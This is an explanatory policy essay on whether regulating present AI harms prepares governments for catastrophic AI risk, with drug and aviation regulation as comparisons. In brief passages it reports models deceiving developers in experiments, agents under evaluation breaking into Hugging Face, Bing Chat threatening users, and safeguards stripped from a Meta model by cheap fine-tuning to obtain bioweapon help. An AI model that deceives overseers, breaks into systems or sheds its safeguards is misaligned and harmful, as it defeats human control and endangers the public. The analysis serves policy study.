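# Do Rules for Today's AI Harms Prepare Governments for Catastrophic AI Risk?

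## What are present AI harms, catastrophic risks and the rules aimed at each?

AI regulation consists of the laws, agencies and procedures governments use to try to limit the harm AI does. Much of it concerns harm people already suffer, such as when a scammer fakes a celebrity's face or a recruiter's software rejects an applicant for a bad reason. A newer part concerns possibly enormous dangers that have not yet occurred, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about how the two parts relate. Some think governments learn from the everyday cases what they will need for the extreme ones, while others think the everyday rules focus governments on the wrong problems.

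### Harm now and catastrophe later

A present harm is damage that deployed AI systems already do to identifiable people, such as discrimination, fraud, privacy loss or injury. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an article from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, opens with a woman who thought the actor Brad Pitt had contacted her. She was the victim of a costly deepfake scam, a fraud that uses AI-made images, video or sound of a real person. The other standard example is hiring software that ranks CVs and rules out a qualified applicant because of her sex or ethnic background. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the European Union's main AI law, notes that often nobody can find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard for the applicant to show that the employer treated her unfairly.

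Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, very large economic damage or an irreversible loss of human control. One case is AI that helps people obtain biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking such weapons. This result is weaker than proof of danger. The other case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can regain control of it. The evidence for this risk is more contested. Researchers have seen models deceive their developers in experiments, but they disagree about whether those experiments predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

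California's SB 53, a 2025 statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold for catastrophe at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The AI model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evading the control of its developer or user. Fifty people is far fewer than most writers on AI catastrophe have in mind. But the single-incident condition narrows the definition, because a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each would fall outside it even though they total $2 billion.

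Some cases involve both present harm and catastrophic risk, and cyberattacks by AI agents are the clearest example. An agent is software that uses an AI model and other tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. When agents break into a company's servers, the company is an identifiable victim with a loss it can describe. The same skills could kill people if used against a power grid or a hospital network, so SB 53 includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among its routes to catastrophe. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* covers both concerns. It was filed against OpenAI in November 2026, after agents that the company was evaluating broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and it seeks safeguards to protect the public now and from greater risks in future. The case doesn't perfectly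 fit the definition of present harm, because OpenAI had not released the experimental models that did the damage.

Both kinds of danger can come from the same model. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are AI models that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so last year's frontier model may not be one today. Officials have not settled on a name for frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares "dual-use foundation models", a term from American federal policy, with the European "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and warns that the two are not synonyms.

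### What a government needs, and four tools it can use

Regulatory capacity is the legal powers, skilled staff, information, money and working procedures that a government needs to regulate well. A government can have some of these and lack others. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff days before those powers took effect. National governments have moved more slowly. The Yicai article noted that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their single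 contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025.

In a third-party audit, someone independent of a company examines the company or its systems against stated criteria. An auditor of hiring software might compare the rates at which it rejects men and women. An auditor of a frontier model might check whether its safeguards stop it from helping with a weapon, which requires different skills and much deeper access. The auditor's independence can be weak, because the company often chooses and pays the auditor. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but that description is not an audit against criteria set by the state.

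In an incident report, a company, user or victim tells a body responsible for the system what went wrong. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), these reports can help engineers stop a failure from recurring, officials spot an unfamiliar risk or check whether safeguards work, and insurers price their policies. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), as quoted by the research blog beSpacific, counts harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems as an incident, so an accident before release can qualify. The OECD also defines hazards, and techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms* summarizes a serious hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or disaster. This is similar to a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.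 In California, a frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A specialist agency is a public body whose staff work on one subject long enough to know the technology, the companies and the excuses those companies often make. It can write detailed rules that a legislature doesn't have time to write. New York is setting one up inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The new office will administer the state's frontier AI law and enforce parts of it against large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It can also make its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

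In an enforcement case, such as California's suit against OpenAI, a public authority accuses a company of breaking the law and seeks a penalty or an order to change its conduct. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation, and the surrender of any profits from them. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders probably matter more than the penalties, unless the court counts a very large number of violations. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Unlike most settlements, a case that reaches judgment also leaves a ruling that later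 courts can apply to other companies.

### One chatbot under three kinds of rule

Tools need a trigger, a test for who must do what. Suppose a company trains a large general-purpose model and sells access to it as a chatbot. A bank uses the chatbot for loan applications, and a teenager talks to it in the evenings. The company's engineers use a stronger version that nobody outside the company has seen. This is internal deployment, a developer's own use or testing of a model that it has not released.

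Under a use-based rule, duties depend on what an AI system is used for. Such a rule would cover both the bank's loan decisions and its paperwork. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to prepare risk management plans and impact assessments wherever a system's decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking. The teenager's conversations would need a different use-based rule. Some states have considered bills on companion chatbots and on mental health treatment, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). The engineers' work would trigger no duties unless legislators had listed it as a covered use.

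Under a model-based rule, duties depend on properties of the model, so the bank and the teenager no longer affect them. The usual property is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. If the model behind the chatbot took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), its developer would owe duties however the model was used, possibly even before release. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that compute is an appealing measure because, for a given type of model, it tracks capability closely, officials can measure it with relative ease, and a high threshold spares small developers. But better methods can weaken the link between compute and capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think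 it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Under an entity-based rule, duties depend on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this design for frontier AI and suggest, as an example, applying it to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If the chatbot's maker spent that much, the rule could cover both the public chatbot and the engineers' unreleased version. It could also cover risks that have little to do with any model's properties, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a rival state that steals a valuable algorithm. The rule would not cover a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

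### The laws that recur

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) says the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and classifies others as high-risk, including CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that all providers of general-purpose models must document them, and that providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattack and loss of human control. The Commission began enforcing the rules for models in August 2026, but the rules for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

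SB 53 covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it places heavier duties on those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, but they choose their own danger thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that legislators amended the act to replace a compute test for "large frontier developers" with a revenue test. This moved that part of the law from a model-based to an entity-based design. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version keeps a 72-hour deadline for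 incident reports but omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts.

General consumer and privacy law is older than any of these and also applies to AI companies. California's Unfair Competition Law, the main basis of the suit against OpenAI, forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Privacy laws such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation limit what organisations may do with personal data. The European Commission says existing law gives some protection against AI's dangers, but not enough.

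### The two questions

The stepping-stone claim is that regulating present harms gives governments abilities they can later use against catastrophic risk. It depends first on whether those abilities transfer. An official who has spent five years working on biased hiring software may know how to run an investigation but be unable to judge a test of an AI model's knowledge of biological weapons. Evidence for the claim therefore has to show governments using particular powers, people or procedures from present-harm regulation to address catastrophic risk.

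Whether rules for present harms prepare governments for catastrophic risk also depends on lock-in, which occurs when an early legal design becomes costly to replace even though a better one is known. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger as one side of an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. If use-based rules for present harms produce lock-in, governments could gain skilled staff and good procedures but still have a law that regulates companies using AI, such as banks, when the danger lies in the model itself.

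## Why would rules for today's harms help with later catastrophes?

The stepping-stone claim began as advice about coalitions, which held that people worried about biased software and people worried about human extinction could campaign for some of the same laws. Writers later added that those laws would leave governments better prepared for future dangers. This second claim is harder to support, because a law can satisfy both groups even if governments learn nothing from it that they will need later.

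American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). If the laws among these that address everyday harms also build capacity to handle catastrophic risk, governments are doing part of their preparation without extra work.

### From shared policies to groundwork

Around 2020, people working on AI policy fell loosely into two groups, one concerned with visible problems such as surveillance and the other with much more capable future systems. GovAI's 2020 essay *AI Governance* argued that investing in the field was valuable for either concern. It made this case for research and did not specify which rules should be written.

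In 2021, scholars of AI policy borrowed an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example. In AI policy, someone who fears election fraud and someone who fears that a future regime could use AI to make its values permanent might both support rules against AI disinformation. Such agreements can collapse when the technology changes, because the two sides haven't worked out how their reasons differ. They can also shrink to a principle that everyone accepts but nobody can enforce, such as "responsible AI".

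The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* applied this approach to particular policies. The center, which is concerned with society-wide risks from AI, picked out three existing proposals for addressing present harms: legal liability for developers and scrutiny of general-purpose AI throughout its development, both from the AI Now Institute, and human oversight of automated decisions, from the European Union's draft AI Act. Rules on training data, for example, might reduce bias and also make a model less likely to learn a goal its designers did not intend. The one-page document gives no evidence for the second benefit. It also gives little support to use-based rules, because AI Now wanted duties on the companies that make general-purpose models as well as on those that apply them.

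In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue that regulating immediate harms lays the groundwork for regulating more dangerous AI. Legislators can amend an existing law instead of starting afresh. Lawsuits over immediate harms can expose a malfunctioning system before the damage spreads, and a requirement to screen models before release would give officials a chance to catch dangerous ones.

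Yet the same authors want "systemic" regulation, meaning regulation of AI as a technology, starting in research and development. They call rules for individual applications brittle and porous because such rules miss unforeseen harms. They still favour specific laws against AI discrimination or fraud and see no reason to think these would impede other laws, though people who worry about lock-in dispute this.

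In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) thought a feud in Washington between AI "doomers" and "ethicists" was clearing the way for industry lobbyists. The agenda they proposed for both camps included more expertise in government, a better science of measuring AI, third-party audits, incident tracking, disclosure and clear liability. For example, federal agencies could require an independent auditor to certify at least some of the AI they buy, and Congress could create an AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit listed companies.

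The most careful version of this argument comes from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on packaging is process regulation. They argue that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process regulation goals, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by outsiders, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United States had fully adopted one, a government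 AI institute.

The scheme relies heavily on documentation. Companies have a reason not to write down dangers, since an opposing lawyer can later show the document to a jury. If the law requires every developer to record its risks and lets courts compare those records, leaving risks out is no longer the safer choice, and careful developers look better than careless ones.

Much of what these authors recommend would apply directly to frontier developers, and none of them argues that a government should regulate hiring software to practise for a pandemic. Their work therefore strongly supports building general regulatory capacity, but it gives weaker support to the idea that use-based rules are the way to build it.

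### Five ways the help could arrive

According to the stepping-stone claim, rules for today's harms help with later catastrophes by providing five things: reusable tools, trained staff, better information, amendable law and precedent, and political support. Any of these can fail while the others work.

Tools developed for today's harms can also help with catastrophic risks. One such tool is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A red team that checks for toxic outputs also learns how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains, as Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) point out in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. But for red teaming or audits to transfer, the test has to resemble the danger. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology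 asked a Meta model for help in acquiring the 1918 influenza virus. The model refused, but it answered after the researchers spent about $200 on extra training that removed its safeguards. Testers who looked only for toxic language in the released version would have missed this risk. An agency with red-teaming experience would know how to hire testers and demand their results, but it would still need a different test.

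Staff who work on today's AI rules can help with later catastrophes only if much of what they learn is general and they are still in government when the danger comes. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy* gives an encouraging example from outside AI. California set up its Air Resources Board in the 1960s. According to the economist Dallas Burtraw, the expertise and trust the board gained from managing air quality made possible the state's later cap-and-trade programme, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. However, the board had decades to learn, and smoke and carbon dioxide often come from the same chimneys, whereas biased lending and a model's hacking skills have less in common.

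Rules for today's harms could also produce information that helps prevent later catastrophes. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened users. The assistant couldn't hurt anyone directly, but Casper and colleagues regret that Microsoft never published a report on the technical and management choices behind its behaviour, since developers of more powerful agents might have learned from them. A reporting rule for minor incidents could have required such a report. These reports would help only if future systems fail in ways that resemble present failures. Arnold and Toner note that many people expect this because they think later models will be scaled-up versions of current ones or will at least share some of their features.

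Regulators still have to collect the right information. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite that record as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. A database that includes only harms that have already happened could give regulators the same false comfort about AI. The reports must also reach an office that can use them. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI informed the European AI Office after the Hugging Face incident, while recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

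Amending a law is quicker than writing one only if the old law roughly fits the new problem, and a law's definitions can become outdated quickly. California's SB 1047, a frontier safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1, its highly capable reasoning system. Had SB 1047 become law, changing the threshold would have taken a new bill, while an agency with power to update the definition could have acted much sooner. Amending a federal law would be harder still, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Similarly, a court ruling that a lender must explain an automated refusal is a useful precedent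 against a frontier developer only if the judge's reasoning covers a duty that the developer also owes.

Finally, early rules can build political support for later ones, but only if they create allies who will also want those. Early rules might instead persuade legislators that they have already dealt with AI. Of these mechanisms, political support has the most evidence, though most of that evidence comes from outside AI.

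### Building capacity directly

Winter and Bullock, who both work at the Institute for Law & AI, agree that governments should build capacity early. Their argument rests on four assumptions. AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Some government oversight is inevitable because the technology will have military as well as civilian uses. The institutions for that oversight take years to build. They conclude that governments should build these institutions now and hold back most substantive rules until the risks are clearer.

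Their programme would require frontier developers to publish safety policies and report sensitive details to government. It would also protect employees who disclose serious dangers, even when no one has broken a law. They consider SB 53 too narrow because it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risk. They would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, into statute and increase its funding. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency, and they want independent audits once reporting is in place. They would accept enormous waste in public spending for a small improvement in the odds, but they are much more careful with rules that might slow innovation.

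This is a strong case for building capacity, but it gives no particular reason to regulate present harms first. Officials can learn to evaluate frontier models by doing it directly. A law on hiring software would teach them this indirectly at best, and Winter and Bullock's argument suggests it may also have a drawback, because they believe regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Still, they don't want to repeal present-harm laws wholesale. They opposed a 2025 proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because it would have closed off options before any federal law existed. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Bullock (2026) adds that the strategy is compatible with liability for AI harms and with rules that require companies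 to manage risk but let them choose how.

One reply from defenders of stepping stones is that officials learn to enforce rules by enforcing them against companies with good lawyers, and an agency that only prepares for catastrophes gets little practice. Winter and Bullock can answer this fairly easily, since reporting duties on frontier developers also need enforcing.

The other reply is that rules for today's harms may be more likely to survive a change of government. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies building the most advanced models report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have obliged about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, and hardly anyone outside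 the field would have noticed. Victims, lawyers and campaign groups have a stake in laws against discrimination or fraud, so they might defend an agency's budget when ministers or presidents change. That is an advantage if the staff they protect can also work on the most advanced AI. But capacity built specifically for catastrophic risk can survive a change of government too. Britain's AI Security Institute has kept the support of two governments from opposing parties, and it has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

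### How much has to transfer?

The disagreement is partly about timing. Suppose a government needs three years to build competence in frontier AI, and danger is equally likely to arrive in year 2, 4 or 8. The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare three plans.

| Plan | Ready in | In time for danger in | Chance of being ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start frontier work now | Year 3 | Years 4 and 8 | 2 in 3 |
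| Start in year 2, with nothing shared | Year 5 | Year 8 | 1 in 3 |
| Start in year 2, with half the build already finished through present-harm work | Year 3.5 | Years 4 and 8 | 2 in 3 |

In the last plan, rules for today's harms have already supplied half of the three-year build, so only a year and a half remains. The late start then does as well as the early one, and the public has had some protection from fraud and discrimination meanwhile. No plan in the table is ready if the danger comes in year 2.

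Whether a government is ready in time depends on how much of the three-year build its work on present harms supplies. If that share is *s*, a government that turns to frontier AI in year 2 is ready in year 2 + 3(1 − *s*), so *s* must be at least one third for it to be ready by year 4. If *s* is only a quarter, it is ready in year 4.25, three months too late, and its chance falls back to one in three.

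That sharp cutoff comes from allowing only three dates for the danger. If the danger is equally likely to arrive at any moment over the eight years, starting now gives a 62.5% chance of being ready, while starting in year 2 gives 37.5% if none of the build is shared. Sharing half the build raises the late start's chance to about 56%, and it matches the early start only when two thirds is shared.

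The answer also depends on what the government would otherwise have done. If it was going to ignore frontier AI until year 2, it loses nothing by regulating present harms first, and it gains if enough transfers. But a government that was ready to begin frontier work today can lose a great deal by postponing it because officials are busy with chatbots and lenders. In the three-date example, with a quarter transferring, that delay cuts its chance from two in three to one in three.

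Doing some of the work early also doesn't necessarily save time. Suppose an agency needs six months to recruit investigators and three years to assemble people who can evaluate a frontier model, and it can do both at once. A head start on recruiting investigators would then save no time. Present-harm regulation helps most if it builds whatever takes longest, which Winter and Bullock suggest is scarce expertise, secure testing and flexible legal powers. Consumer regulators might acquire the powers, but it's harder to see how they would acquire the secure testing.

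### Do weak rules lead to strong ones?

Tokson and colleagues argue that a political culture that recognises one kind of AI risk is more likely to recognise another. Their longer article compares this with climate change, citing research in which experiencing its effects predicted a change in people's opinions about it. But passing a law takes more than a change of opinion. Legislators have sometimes followed weak rules with strong ones and sometimes stopped at the weak ones. Even when strong rules followed weak ones, growing public concern might have produced both.

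Psychologists have studied a smaller version of the question for decades. The foot-in-the-door technique means making a small request before a larger one. In the field experiment in *To comply or not comply*, researchers asked 30 people to answer eight questions in a telephone survey, a request so small that almost anyone would agree. They asked another 32 people to answer 50 questions, expecting them to refuse. They then asked both groups to answer 30 questions.

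A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues, which statistically combined the results of many studies, found mixed evidence for the technique, with some results opposite to those predicted. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), another meta-analysis, reported a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions, so the technique accounted for about 3% of the variation in whether people complied. The technique worked only for requests with some social benefit, and the length of time between the two requests made no difference.

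Asking for too much first, which psychologists call the door-in-the-face tactic, has a similar record. The 1984 analysis found a correlation of 0.15 for it. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) found that it raised the number of people who said yes but had no significant effect on what they then did. California's recent history looks more like this second tactic, since the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and the less demanding SB 53 became law a year later. But one state is too little evidence to draw a conclusion, and the governor may have just preferred the second bill.

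These experiments can show something about individual legislators. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) attributes the effect to several psychological processes, including people's wish to be consistent and their tendency to infer what they are like from what they have done. A senator who voted for a chatbot law might therefore feel some pull towards a frontier bill. But the telephone experiments involved no lobbying between the first call and the second. A legislature also has committees, party leaders and donors, and an election may replace the members who voted for the first law, so the experiments can't supply a probability that one statute will lead to another.

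Climate policy is a better comparison because it involves governments. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing. This doesn't prove that the early policies caused the later ones, but there is a plausible account of how they could have. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) models such sequences, with examples from Germany and California. Burtraw's explanation is that early support for renewable energy created businesses and interest groups that then lobbied for stronger climate policy.

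The order of benefits and costs seems to matter. *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) examines the theory that policies which first create benefits can later raise support for higher carbon prices. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) concludes that decarbonisation goes best when industrial policies, the "carrots", come before carbon taxes, the "sticks". Most present-harm rules for AI start with sticks. They give banks and employers new duties, and those companies may well resent the next law more because they paid to comply with the last. The closest equivalent to the solar industry would be an industry of AI auditors and safety testers, who would profit from stricter rules and could lobby for them. So the climate evidence supports present-harm rules that create such an industry more than rules that mainly create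 paperwork for users of AI.

Casper and colleagues suggest a route that relies less on political momentum. They reply to critics who fear a slippery slope that if process rules lead to substantive ones, it will be because the information they produced persuaded policymakers. On this account, a weak rule helps in this way only if it reveals something alarming, no matter how many legislators voted for it.

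Weak rules can also make products less safe until stronger ones take effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this in a mathematical model where a developer builds a general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it for a use such as medicine. The two share the revenue, and each can pay to make the product safer. If the law sets a minimum safety level for the specialist alone, the developer can spend less on safety and leave the specialist to make up the difference.

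A rule can leave a product less safe than no rule would. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the developer and the specialist split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit. The product's safety is 2, and the developer's profit is 3, its revenue of 4 minus its cost of 1. Now suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.8. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must supply all 1.8 units, at a cost of 3.24. Its half of the 7.2 in revenue is 3.6, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer also receives 3.6 and spends nothing, so it earns more than the 3 it made without the law. The law has reduced the product's safety from 2 to 1.8.

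The model uses no data from real companies and reduces safety to a single number. The effect also depends on the minimum safety standard being lower than what the market would have delivered anyway. Still, the model describes a real temptation for developers under use-based rules, which often fall on the bank or hospital using the AI. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards on both companies can avoid the problem and leave both better off than without regulation.

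## What happened in other industries that began by regulating everyday harms?

Laufer and colleagues modelled imaginary companies, but drug makers, airlines, banks and chemical manufacturers have real histories under regulation, some more than a century long. In each industry, governments began with familiar problems, such as mislabelled medicine or a failed local bank, and later faced a much larger danger. Their existing regulation helped a great deal with drugs and partly with aircraft and banks, but the first chemicals law hindered them for forty years.

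### Drugs: from labels to approval

In 1906 Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which dealt with adulterated and falsely labelled goods. The agency that became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could remove a bad product once it was on sale, but companies didn't have to test a drug before selling it.

*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes what this gap allowed. In 1937 a Tennessee company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug for streptococcal infections, and dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people in 15 states died after taking it, many of them children with sore throats.

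Selling an untested poison was legal. The FDA could seize the medicine only for mislabelling, because the company had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Almost the whole field force of 239 inspectors and chemists, who had been hired to check labels, went through order slips, questioned salesmen and searched homes. They recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. If the recovered medicine had killed people at the same rate as the rest, about 4,000 more would have died. That estimate is crude, since newspapers and radio stations were already broadcasting warnings.

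A bill to replace the 1906 law had sat in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. Congress passed it after the deaths, requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. FDA's *1962 Drug Amendments* explains a weakness in the new power, which was that an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened.

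In September 1960 an American company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a German sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence until doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts 17 cases in the United States and more than 2,500 in Germany, although the American population was about three times West Germany's. Some of the 17 cases came from experimental samples the company had given doctors, as the 1938 law permitted.

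Congress closed that gap in 1962. The changes included stricter control of drug trials and a requirement to prove that drugs work, according to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*. The FDA also had to assess the effectiveness of every drug introduced since 1938. There were nearly 3,500 of them, and Congress provided no money for the work, according to the National Academies' *Challenges for the FDA* (2007).

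### How the drug agency grew, and what its historian thinks about AI

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2007) that the FDA's reputation and power strengthened each other, and he disagrees that disasters built the agency. According to a former FDA employee's review of the book in Asterisk, the 1937 deaths got little news coverage until a government report drew attention to a young white girl who had died. In 1962, the drug bill was failing when a Senate subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*. In both cases, the agency had already been pressing for the new powers and had just shown that it could do its job.

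Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* describes the same book as an account of officials who exploited opportunities to expand their influence. The two readings are compatible, because an agency that wants more power has a motive to prepare for the next danger.

The agency's staff and expertise grew after it received the new powers. The 1962 law led to a major expansion of the division that reviewed new drugs, according to PharmTech. The agency also gained what Carpenter calls conceptual power, the ability to set the terms in which others think. It codified the phases of clinical trials and defined "safety" and "efficacy", and companies reorganised around those definitions.

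A regulator can lose the public trust and staff it has built up. The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job on drug safety and effectiveness fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006, after the agency responded slowly to evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks. In March 2025 the health department proposed cutting about 3,500 full-time posts at the FDA, according to GAO, Congress's audit office.

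In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether the FDA's method would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go on. The regulator's veto makes companies take the tests seriously, but that pressure weakens once a drug is on the market. Researchers who checked on drugs approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

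Drugs suit this method because a molecule is fixed and officials can identify it, companies find it hard to develop and sell one in secret, and doctors have spent decades measuring how drugs do harm. Frontier models fit it poorly. Developers and users can modify a model after its release, so it's unclear when it becomes a new product. A thief could also copy and run an unreleased model, whereas a drug that fails its trials goes unused. No one has a settled list of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, let alone the probability of each.

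Carpenter and Ezell still think regulators could overcome some of these obstacles by learning from lighter rules, such as registration and reporting. These rules would apply directly to frontier developers, as would much of what Casper and colleagues recommend.

The American government may have skipped the learning stage. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that an Anthropic model had been unavailable for weeks over safety concerns and that OpenAI had delayed one of its own, reportedly at the White House's request. Cato said nobody knew what would make a model safe enough to release. If that account is right, officials have something like the FDA's power to block products, but lack the definitions that make the FDA's decisions predictable.

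### Aviation: reports of near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way as the TWA crew and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to Connell (2016), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that United warned its own pilots but other airlines heard nothing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes and enforces American flight safety rules, had also received the information. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

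The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and close calls, and expert analysts remove anything that identifies a person or company before sharing the reports. The FAA provides most of the money, but NASA runs the system because few pilots would confess an error to an agency that can suspend their licences.

In return, the FAA won't fine or suspend a pilot who reports a violation within ten days, although it may still record the violation. The protection excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents, as well as pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. In effect, the FAA gives up some small penalties to learn about errors it would otherwise never hear of. The arrangement depends on trust, and NASA says it has never revealed who filed a report.

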